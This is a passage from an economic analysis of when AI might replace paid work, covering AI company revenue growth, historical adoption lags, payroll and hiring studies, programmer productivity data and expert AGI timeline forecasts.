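| Booked revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 4.6 times | Mid-2028 |
| Annualised revenue, July to October 2026 | 2.3 times | Late 2029 |

The three dates span two years, and even the latest is based on the assumption that growth stops slowing. Revenue is also limited by how much the world spends on wages, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel puts at more than $50 trillion a year. If AI sellers captured 20 percent of that, they would earn about $10 trillion. Anthropic alone would reach that figure at the end of 2028 if its revenue kept growing tenfold each year. Growth has to slow well before then, and Anthropic warns in its filing that it may slow significantly.

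Part of the slowdown in the third quarter came from lower prices. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Without them, growth would have been about 52 percent. Because the price of AI output of a given quality is falling quickly, the amount of work AI does is growing faster than revenue. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a run of unpopular models, stronger competition from OpenAI and perhaps a seasonal dip in use. In October he thought growth would probably pick up again in the fourth quarter.

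OpenAI's growth has slowed more sharply. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below its internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). It had grown 50 percent between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). The Journal's anonymous sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2. OpenAI says its annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter.

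Two flat months at one company are weak evidence that demand for AI is levelling off. Customers who disliked GPT-6.2 could buy from Anthropic or Google, and Forlini reports that Google's latest model is gaining market share. OpenAI also does not say how it calculates its run rate. The combined revenue of all sellers would be a better measure, but Google and Amazon do not publish comparable figures.

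Anthropic's revenue also comes from a narrow range of uses. Parekh attributes its growth to Claude Code, a programming agent, and Claude Cowork, a similar tool for office work. Programmers adopt new software quickly and can check much of what it produces, so extrapolating from their spending probably gives too early a date for other knowledge work.

### How long electricity and computers took

Sceptics often point out that earlier technologies took decades to change how people worked. The economic historian Paul David made the best-known comparison, with electricity, in 1990. Power stations began selling electricity in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. They took roughly another twenty years to reach half. Many owners kept their steam engines until they wore out, and others simply put an electric motor where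 the steam engine had been. The large gains came when firms gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the factory around the flow of work.

Computers also spread well before their benefits showed up in economic statistics. IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, and in 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity figures. American productivity growth picked up around 1995, about 14 years after the IBM launch. The same lag from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 would end in 2036, close to the ten-year case.

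The logistic formula gives a speed of about 0.5 a year for AI in the Census survey, more than three times the speed of about 0.15 for factory electrification. This comparison overstates AI's relative speed because David's figure measures the share of power that came from electricity, while the Census counts any firm that used AI at all in the past two weeks.

Firms adopting AI may not have to repeat the slowest part of electrification, which was waiting for old machinery to wear out. Baslandze and colleagues found that, unlike in earlier waves of information technology, the typical firm adopting AI buys little new equipment. It rents the software by subscription, while a few large companies pay for the data centres.

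Reorganising the work still takes time. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. Anthropic interviewed its own customers, who are probably more enthusiastic about AI than most firms, and even they had to change how people worked to get the most from it.

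### Frictions or missing abilities

The history is a good guide only if habits, approvals and old procedures are what hold AI back. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), Dwarkesh Patel argued the opposite to Amodei, calling diffusion "cope" that people use when a model cannot do something.

Patel argues that an AI should be easier to bring into a company than a new employee. It can read the company's documents and messages in minutes, and an employer can deploy any number of copies of a model it has already vetted. Recruiting people is slow and risky, yet firms do it all the time because people are useful. Patel infers that if firms still prefer people, the models must lack something important.

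He thinks they can't learn on the job. His video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's preferences. A language model might do a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from a transcript, but he can't help it improve the way he would an employee. He considers programming an exception because the code records most of what a newcomer needs to know.

Amodei replied that the delays are real even for a product that works. Claude Code is easy to set up, but individual developers and start-ups adopt it many months before a large food company does. At the large company, the legal department has to approve it, it has to pass security and compliance checks, and managers have to plan how thousands of developers will start using it. Amodei expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly.

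He also doubts that learning on the job is essential. A model can read about a million tokens at once, which would take a person days or weeks, and Amodei thinks this may replace much of what employees learn in their first months. He saw a good chance that models would learn on the job within a year or two, and expected AI companies to earn trillions of dollars even without that ability.

They disagree less than it first seems, because Amodei accepts that current models are not yet the "country of geniuses in a data center" that he expects. He guessed that such AI would arrive in one to two years, and that trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years later, or at most five. That delay also limits how much computing he is willing to buy. Counting from February 2026, the revenue would arrive between about 2028 and 2033. Chips bought today with a five-year life would wear out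 in 2031, within that range.

If Patel is right, today's adoption curve is a poor guide to the date, because use could grow slowly until models gain the missing ability and then jump. If frictions are the main obstacle, the curve should continue more smoothly, and firms that have started to reorganise should pull ahead of those that haven't, even with the same models.

The evidence so far supports both views. When Baslandze and colleagues asked executives why their firms were not investing in AI, two of the leading answers, untrained staff and privacy concerns, were frictions. Two others, immature technology and uncertain capabilities, are closer to Patel's explanation. Anthropic has fewer frictions than almost any other company but is still short of human attention. The shortage is partly due to the agents' limits, because staff could read less of their work if they could trust it. Epoch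 AI's test in November, in which no model met its standard for staff work, also supports Patel's view. Anthropic's enormous revenue growth supports Amodei's, at least in programming, where Patel's objection is weakest.

Three kinds of data would help settle the argument. One is a comparison of new firms with established ones doing the same work. A start-up has no old procedures to change, so if start-ups in accounting or marketing keep hiring people for tasks that AI supposedly does well, frictions can't be the reason.

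Another source of evidence is how existing customers' usage changes in the weeks around a model release. If they suddenly hand over more kinds of task when a better model appears, the earlier model's ability was limiting their use. If the amount they hand over depends mainly on how long they have had the tool, the limit was frictions in adopting it. AI companies hold these records and could publish them in aggregate.

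The most direct evidence would come from firms recording why a person still does each task. These records would separate friction, such as a pending security review, from missing ability, such as when an employee takes a task back after the AI gets it wrong. Patel's own test would also work. An AI and a new video editor would get the same six months of feedback, and Patel would then see whose edits he prefers.

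## What hiring, pay and productivity show so far

If AI were already replacing people, some firms would be paying for fewer hours than they would without it. Economists look for this in payroll records, job advertisements and household surveys. The clearest change so far is that firms are hiring fewer young people into the occupations most exposed to AI. Economists disagree about how much of the decline AI has caused.

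### Comparing exposed and less exposed workers

Nobody can observe the same economy without AI, so most studies compare occupations. Researchers rank them by exposure score and check whether employment in the most exposed ones has changed differently since ChatGPT came out in November 2022:

> estimated effect = change in exposed occupations - change in less exposed occupations

Economists call this difference-in-differences. It relies on the assumption that the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI.

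The result is a gap between exposed occupations and the rest, and it can be much larger than the number of jobs lost. If employment in exposed occupations falls from 100 to 90 while employment elsewhere rises from 100 to 111, the exposed group is 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace. The gap is also 19 percent if exposed employment stays at 100 and the rest grows to 123. A graduate who takes a less exposed job instead of becoming a junior programmer counts twice, because one group loses a worker and the other gains one, although total employment is unchanged.

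Other events could have pushed the two groups apart at about the same time. The Federal Reserve began its steepest interest rate increases in forty years in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. Many firms also hired far more people than usual during the pandemic, then slowed their hiring.

Firms' explanations for job cuts don't settle whether AI caused them, because a company may rather tell investors that AI made staff unnecessary than admit that it hired too many. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues that firms have used AI as a scapegoat, since until December 2025 it could not do the jobs they were cutting. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) quotes him alongside executives who expect the opposite.

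### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most discussed study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), uses monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. It found the 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 that Tawil cites. That estimate controls for shocks to each firm. Without the control, job cuts across a struggling software company would look like an effect of AI.

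The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which covers millions of workers up to June, puts the employment gap for young workers at 19 percent. Smith's (2026) *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* gives 15 percent for July 2025 on the same measure, so the gap grew by about four points in eleven months. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, with little change in how many leave, and is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Base pay has barely moved. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the *Canaries* revision reports no displacement across the economy as a whole.

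Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, attribute the original result to interest rates. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, but their argument rests on public dates and a large set of job advertisements. Advertisements in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, only three months after OpenAI gave firms a way to build ChatGPT into their own software. Few companies could have redesigned their work and cut staff that quickly.

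They also show how a general hiring freeze can look as if it targets young workers. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and nobody is hired or laid off for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds leave it and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Older groups stay level, since younger colleagues age into them. Job advertisements for junior and senior posts in the exposed occupations did fall roughly in parallel.

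Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that the most exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. Their data on rate sensitivity are coarse and do not separate young workers from older ones. They also conceded part of the argument about timing. With the firm controls, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, and other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall.

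The interest-rate explanation therefore fits 2022 and 2023 best. It is weaker at explaining why the gap kept widening until mid-2026, well after rates peaked. The ageing effect explains why the youngest group shrinks first in any slowdown, but it can explain the gap only if hiring also stayed weaker in exposed occupations than elsewhere. AI is one plausible reason for that.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The gap shrinks when the economists account for education, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use. After improvements to the data, the estimates with firm controls depend more on the statistical method.

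### What other data show

Government and private data partly support the payroll study. Tucker, at the Census Bureau, found similar patterns by age and industry in administrative records. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs repeated the comparison using online career profiles and found a 20 percent gap for the youngest workers by August 2026. Esposito and Zhang, who cite this result, add that Revelio also found a 7 percent gap for workers of all ages in the most exposed occupations, a gap that the ADP data do not show.

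Studies of broader groups mostly find little effect. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) describe the effects on the labour market as small and somewhat mixed in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve staff completed mostly in June. They see some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, and think most of the transition is still ahead. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) lists several studies that found no aggregate effect, including two from the Budget Lab at Yale, and one by Johnston and Makridis that found employment rose in exposed sectors, although its data end in 2024. The Budget Lab's analysis of 14 October again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

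These results need not conflict. If young workers in highly exposed occupations make up 2 percent of all employment, a 19 percent shortfall among them would be less than 0.4 percent of all jobs, too small for most surveys of the whole economy to detect.

Findings also depend on which outcome researchers measure. Fairlie and Wu looked at unemployment among recent college graduates in the summer of 2026, when a new class was looking for work. They found no significant rise compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking, or had not started, added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion. However, their study counts a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a job in a shop as employed, while ADP's records show one fewer programmer.

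Fairlie and Wu found some link between graduate unemployment in 2026 and occupations that can be done remotely. The effects of remote work and AI are hard to separate because these jobs also tend to be exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the gap they found remains after they control for remote work, but Lambert and Schindler, cited in the Stanford review, say remote work explains the fall in junior hiring in their data.

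Researchers at the St. Louis Fed emphasise different causes for the difficulties facing young workers and newcomers. *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* attributes nearly half of the rise in young workers' unemployment in the bank's district to shifts in demand related to AI. *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes a "low-hire, low-fire" market in which firms keep their staff but create few vacancies, so newcomers are hurt first.

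*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports the largest estimate of missing jobs, from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. They estimate that the United States has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005 to 2019 trend implies. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers warn that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. The estimate also assumes that the old trend would have continued, which no one can check.

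Even if AI had caused the whole shortfall of 1.5 million jobs, the resulting revenue would support fewer than two one-gigawatt campuses. At $100,000 a job, with AI sellers capturing 20 percent of that, the replaced jobs would bring them $30 billion a year. The one-gigawatt campus needed $18 billion of AI sales.

### Programmers

Programming should show the effects of AI first, because firms use the tools most there. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu thinks there is little evidence of effects on highly skilled workers outside coding, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026).

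In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 merged pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many, although it took ten months to get close to the target.

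Not all of that was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer before and after adopting the tools, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same month. Their main estimate of the gain is 1.46 times, but two stricter methods give only 1.14 to 1.18 times. Heavy users gained far more than light ones, but this may be because productive developers use AI more.

The company did not visibly use the gain to replace programmers. Its total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, which implies that the number of people submitting code grew by roughly half. Some of the new submitters were probably managers who had written little code before. The extra work doubled the load on reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with automated reviews rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Developers later undid changes at the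 same rate as before, so quality did not obviously suffer.

This company's data also allow a rare estimate of the capture share. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer to $856, or about $10,300 a year at the higher rate. If a developer earns $100,000 and AI raises the value of the work by 46 percent, the seller receives about 22 percent of the gain, close to the share in the campus example. On the two stricter estimates, the seller receives more than half. These calculations all assume that an extra pull request is worth as much as an average one, which He and colleagues could not test.

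*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures what happens after code is written. It uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for storing and sharing code, and matches each new user of an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The last column of the table is a simple conversion of the paper's results into the share of developers a firm would need to produce as much as before.

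| Stage of the work | Output with all AI tools, relative to before | Developers needed for the old output |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | 6 percent |
| Saved changes (commits) | 2.8 times | 36 percent |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times | 40 percent |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | 67 percent |
| Software releases | 1.3 times | 77 percent |

Anyone who counted lines of code would conclude that AI could replace nearly all programmers. The figure for releases implies about a quarter, if the finished software is as good. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by people's remaining work, such as reviewing code and launching products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. With equal weights on code and human work, each measured relative to its old level, that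 gives:

> output = (½ × code^(-3) + ½ × human work^(-3))^(-1/3)

Doubling the amount of code raises output by 21 percent, and unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent. Whether AI replaces human work then depends on whether it can also take over review and launch.

Selling the extra software is another problem. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four large app marketplaces they studied, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The marketplaces do not cover software that companies write for themselves, where the benefits may be larger. Both studies end in the first half of 2026, before the most capable programming agents came out.

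### Output per hour and labour's share

American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Output rose at the same rate while hours worked did not change, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December. Employers added only 63,000 jobs a month over the quarter, and Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026) suggests that faster productivity growth could explain the slow hiring.

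If AI were replacing human work, the same hours would produce more output. But quarterly productivity figures swing widely, and the first estimate for this quarter was 3.6 percent. Productivity rose 2.4 percent over the whole year, almost exactly its average growth rate since late 2019. That average is well above the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle, but the improvement started before ChatGPT. Carollo and colleagues attribute the recent pickup mostly to factors that predate generative AI.

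A real effect could also be too small to see in productivity statistics. If AI accounted for all 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, it would have replaced about 0.9 percent of US payroll jobs since 2023. That would have added less than 0.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, too little to detect in such volatile figures.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) report in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, which draws on survey data from firms, that the productivity gains executives see from AI appear to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. The measured gains are smaller than executives perceive.

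Labour's share is the percentage of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. In the third quarter it was 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It is equal to:

> labour share = (hourly pay ÷ output per hour) ÷ price of output

Labour's share of national income falls if AI raises output per hour and pay does not keep up. It also falls if firms raise prices faster than their labour costs rise, or if industries with few workers grow faster than the rest. It fell in the 2000s too, and AI was not the cause. The record low therefore does not show when AI will replace human work.

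### Why job losses may show up before new jobs

Esposito and Zhang argue that the statistics would record AI's job losses before its job gains even if the two eventually balanced. A software company with existing customers can immediately use AI to answer support requests, which reduces the paid hours it needs. An entrepreneur who uses the same AI to build a new product still has to test it, find buyers and win approvals. The entrepreneur may work unpaid for a year or more before hiring anyone, so the new activity appears in payroll data later.

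The historical evidence comes from the spread of computers. Firms that existed before 1978 had 5.7 million fewer employees in 1998 than in 1978. Newer firms added 43 million employees, and by 1998 employed 42 percent of all workers on payrolls.

In the model, hours fall because existing firms need time to sell more after their costs drop. When AI's efficiency improves suddenly, paid hours recover after about three years and end slightly above their old level. When the improvement spreads over seven years, hours fall only slightly, reaching their lowest point in the fourth year and recovering in the seventh. If people choose more leisure as they get richer, hours can stay below the old level for at least fifteen years.

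These mild results depend on a one-time gain of 50 percent in computing efficiency, whereas actual efficiency has been improving several-fold a year. The model also assumes that the human time needed to review AI's work stays fixed. The order of events is therefore more convincing than the size of the losses.

Esposito and Zhang tested the model on job flows in 72 industries up to the first quarter of 2026. Existing workplaces in industries one standard deviation more exposed to language models lost 1.1 points more employment than average, with a standard error of 1.9, so the difference could easily be chance. This result is consistent with either slow replacement or none. Esposito and Zhang expect the first differences to appear in the hiring of newcomers to exposed occupations, where the ADP data show them.

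### How data centres can cost jobs without automating any

Krugman describes how AI could hurt workers even if it never does any of their work. Companies that spend money on data centres are not spending it on other things, and data centres employ few people. The average American worker uses about $700,000 of buildings and equipment, so $8 billion invested elsewhere would support more than 10,000 jobs, compared with about 100 at a data centre once construction ends.

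Krugman applies this to the more than $10 trillion that Van Nieuwerburgh expects hyperscalers to spend on data centres through 2032. He estimates that the capital will employ roughly ten million fewer people than it would have elsewhere. He expects the weaker demand for labour to push down wages rather than raise unemployment by that number, because people would look for other work.

Krugman's argument depends on data centres displacing other investment almost dollar for dollar. If some of the money comes from abroad or would otherwise have gone to shareholders, fewer jobs are lost. Much of the spending also goes to replacing chips after about five years, so $10 trillion of purchases never adds up to $10 trillion of equipment in use at once. Dividing $10 trillion by $700,000 gives about 14 million jobs. Krugman's estimate is already lower than that, but still rough.

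Crowding out of other investment would lower wages and labour's share of income, as replacement would, but it would not save customers any wages or earn the data-centre owner anything. Comparing occupations by their exposure to AI would probably miss this effect, or even show the reverse, because many of the occupations supported by investment in factories and housing have little exposure.

### Signs of replacement at scale

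A few measurements would separate replacement from a weak job market better than total employment does.

| What replacement at scale would look like | Latest evidence |
|---|---|
| Experienced workers in exposed occupations lose jobs, including through layoffs | No gap in ADP data; a 7 percent gap for all ages in Revelio's |
| Pay in exposed occupations falls behind | Little change in base pay |
| Firms that adopt AI use fewer paid hours for the same output than similar firms | Adopters are adding staff faster than other firms, according to Revelio |
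| Losses spread well beyond programming and customer service | Little evidence so far |
| Firms spend thousands of dollars a year on AI per employee | About $10,300 per developer at one software company; a few hundred dollars at the median firm |

No single measure is enough to show whether AI is replacing workers. The firms in Revelio's data that adopted AI may have been growing faster before they bought it, and pay can stay level while firms stop recruiting. The evidence for replacement would be much stronger if hours worked fell and sales held up at the same firms that increased their AI spending.

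Replacement large enough to pay for the data centres would eventually appear in national productivity as well. The $2.5 trillion revenue target implies at least 25 million replaced jobs. If 25 million American jobs were replaced and output stayed the same, output per hour would rise by about 19 percent. Over two years, that would add about 9 points a year to productivity growth, which economists would notice within a few quarters. Over ten years, it would add about 1.7 points a year. Productivity growth has picked up by 0.8 points since 2019, and economists still disagree about why, so they might need several years to attribute a 1.7-point increase to AI.

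## What forecasters and markets expect

To predict a date from test scores, adoption curves or payroll data, forecasters have to judge which trends will continue and for how long. In 2026, their dates for broadly similar events ranged from 2027 to 2050. A buyer of chips that last five years needs to know whether the forecasters disagree about the same event or are predicting different ones.

### The expert panel

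The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, as well as members of the public and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting contests. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* has the institute's latest results on dates, from a survey conducted between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

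The researchers asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. They also asked in which year this would happen, if it does. Their definition of AGI is a system on commercial sale that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks.
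- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 percent probability that it will happen. If it does, the median expert put the chance at 25 percent by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

The year 2050 leaves out the one in five chance that AGI does not come this century. Including it, the expert figures imply roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050, and the chance reaches one half only around 2057. (This multiplies medians from two questions, so it is approximate.)

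The owner of a data centre needs AI to do much less than the panel's test requires. If AI could do most of the work of accountants, analysts and lawyers but not of diplomats, it would fail the test and still replace a great deal of paid work. But the test is too lenient on cost, since no firm saves money by switching to AI that costs five times as much as its staff. If the price of AI output falls by 70 percent a year, as Zhang and colleagues estimate, that AI would cost the same as the staff after about 16 months.

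Experts on the panel seem to expect large effects before AGI. The researchers asked them to place AI's impact by 2040 on the forecaster Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies. Experts gave a 24 percent chance that AI will rank with agriculture and an 11 percent chance that it will rank with the rise of humans. The combined 35 percent is well above the chance of about 20 percent that they give to AGI by 2039.

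### The economists' survey

A different group of researchers surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026. The group included economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Yale, Stanford and the University of Pennsylvania. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises the results, which the National Bureau of Economic Research published as a working paper.

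Respondents estimated the probability that each of three scenarios would most closely match the world in 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI completes coding tasks that take a person five days, manages complex business roles and runs laboratories with some supervision, and robots do basic chores. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every software engineer and runs companies as well as a highly competent chief executive, while robots do nearly all household and factory work. Economists gave the moderate scenario 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent, for a total of 61 percent. AI experts gave the two a combined 62 percent.

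The economists nevertheless expect growth and employment to stay fairly close to their trends. Under rapid progress, they expect annual growth of 3.5 percent instead of 2.5. They expect labour-force participation, the share of adults who work or are looking for work, to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 59.1 percent in 2030 and 55 percent in 2050. They attribute about half of the fall by 2050, equivalent to 10 million jobs, to AI. Their 80 percent range for participation in 2050 is 45.5 to 61 percent.

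If AI replaced ten million jobs at $100,000 each and AI companies kept 20 percent of the savings, they would take in $200 billion a year, less than a tenth of the $2.5 trillion target. But labor force participation does not fall when replaced workers find other jobs, so the economists' forecast could be right even if AI replaces several times as much work as their job-loss figure implies.

Many of the economists explained the gap between their forecasts of AI and of the economy by noting that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity. Others cited shortages of power and chips, an ageing population or trade conflict. The economists therefore disagree with the optimists mostly about how quickly AI will spread through the economy.

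*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* criticizes the institute's panel for also limiting respondents to three scenarios. Someone who expects almost no progress has to choose the slow scenario, even though it describes more progress than they expect. The wording "most closely match" reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The 14 percent likewise includes outcomes well short of the rapid scenario but closer to it than to the moderate one.

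### Individual forecasts

People who work on AI or study it full time tend to give earlier dates. In the February interview, Amodei told Patel that he put the odds of a "country of geniuses in a data center" at about 50 percent within one to three years and 90 percent within ten. He also said he found it hard to see how AI companies would not earn trillions of dollars a year before 2030. His remaining doubt about the ten-year forecast came mostly from wars and other shocks, and from tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

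FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks forecasts of when AI will be able to do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. The forecasters include Amodei, Cotra, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis and the forecasting site Metaculus. Most of the forecasts moved earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025 several moved later, including Amodei's and Metaculus's, and only one moved earlier. Everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date.

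The forecasters in this group publish precise dates and revise them, so the group probably over-represents people who think AI is close. FutureSearch, which includes its own forecast, also admits that fitting some of the forecasts to its definition was a stretch.

Another round of revisions followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had close access to the company and estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached the estimate.

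Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translated this into a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI and then asked when AI would take over AI research entirely. Their milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher". At that point a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. They dated it in several ways:

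| Method | Date of the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the improvement in AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Use only those runs of their full model that match the 1.7-fold figure | February 2027 |

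The model gives the earliest date largely because it assumes that each gain in automation speeds up the next one. All the authors now expect the milestone in 2027, and they put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should shorten but gives a somewhat under 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If development continued at full speed, he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. He also reports that Patel, who argued in February that current models lacked something essential, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

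Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of METR's finding about faster AI research at Anthropic but thinks people are reading too much into it. METR's report did not address the step from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at everything else. People who expect later dates mostly doubt that step, because they think it depends on things such as collecting data in other fields. Tadepalli also suspects that some of the acceleration comes from running experiments with more computing power.

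### How much of the gap comes from definitions

The forecasts differ in what has to happen and in whether anyone has to be able to buy it.

| Forecast | Event | On sale? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Yes | 2050, if this century |
| Economists, winter 2025-26 | The rapid scenario is the closest match | Not required | 14 percent chance by 2030 |
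| Amodei, February 2026 | "Country of geniuses in a data center" | Not required | About even odds by 2027-2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Not required | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | Not required | 35-65 percent chance before 2028 |

The requirement that AI be on sale explains only a small part of the gap between Amodei's forecast and the panel's. Amodei allows at most five years between AI reaching the capability and earning trillions in revenue. Adding five years to the end of his range gives 2034, which is still 16 years before the panel's median of 2050.

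The forecasters with earlier dates are predicting a harder capability than the panel is, and they expect it about two decades sooner. AI that can automate all white-collar work, in the sense Lifland and colleagues use, has to beat top human experts at virtually all tasks, while the panel's AGI only has to beat the 90th percentile on 90 percent of them. On that comparison, most of the gap is real disagreement about timing.

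Definitions matter more when a forecast covers one field. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would replace the staff of a few AI companies, so this forecast is compatible with a much later date for replacing a fifth of knowledge work. Even within one field, the choice of threshold can move the date. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo lowered the 80 percent time horizon he thought AI would need for full coding automation from three years to one. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone makes the date about six months earlier. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubted whether any particular horizon corresponds to full automation, and added forecasting methods based on coding speed-ups and revenue.

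Some of the gap also arises because the panel answered in the spring, before METR's assessment and the autumn's models. In August the most bullish member of the Lifland group still gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November the whole group expected one in 2027. The panel may also give earlier dates next time, but a similar shift of a year or two would leave its median in the late 2040s.

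The remaining dispute is whether skills learned on tasks with checkable answers carry over to the rest of knowledge work. Amodei thinks they already do to a substantial degree. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Neither side is therefore likely to get a clear answer before it has to decide about the next generation of chips.

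### How the forecasts have done so far

The panel's forecasts for 2050 cannot be checked yet, but it also forecast METR's time horizon for the end of 2026. When the survey began, the longest horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours, while superforecasters expected 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

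The experts' forecast implied a doubling about every seven months, close to the trend of 2019 to 2025. A few weeks earlier, Kokotajlo and his colleagues had shortened their estimates of the doubling time to between four and four and a half months. With a doubling time of four months, the forecast for the end of the year would have been more than six hours.

The horizon is now probably well beyond the panel's year-end figure, although its exact value is uncertain. In June, METR (2026) could not put an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities, even using 38 of its own hardest software tasks. Extending the May result at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months gives nearly 11 hours by late November. Naam estimates 26.7 hours for 1 September from a general index of AI ability, while arguing that such figures are a poor guide to real work.

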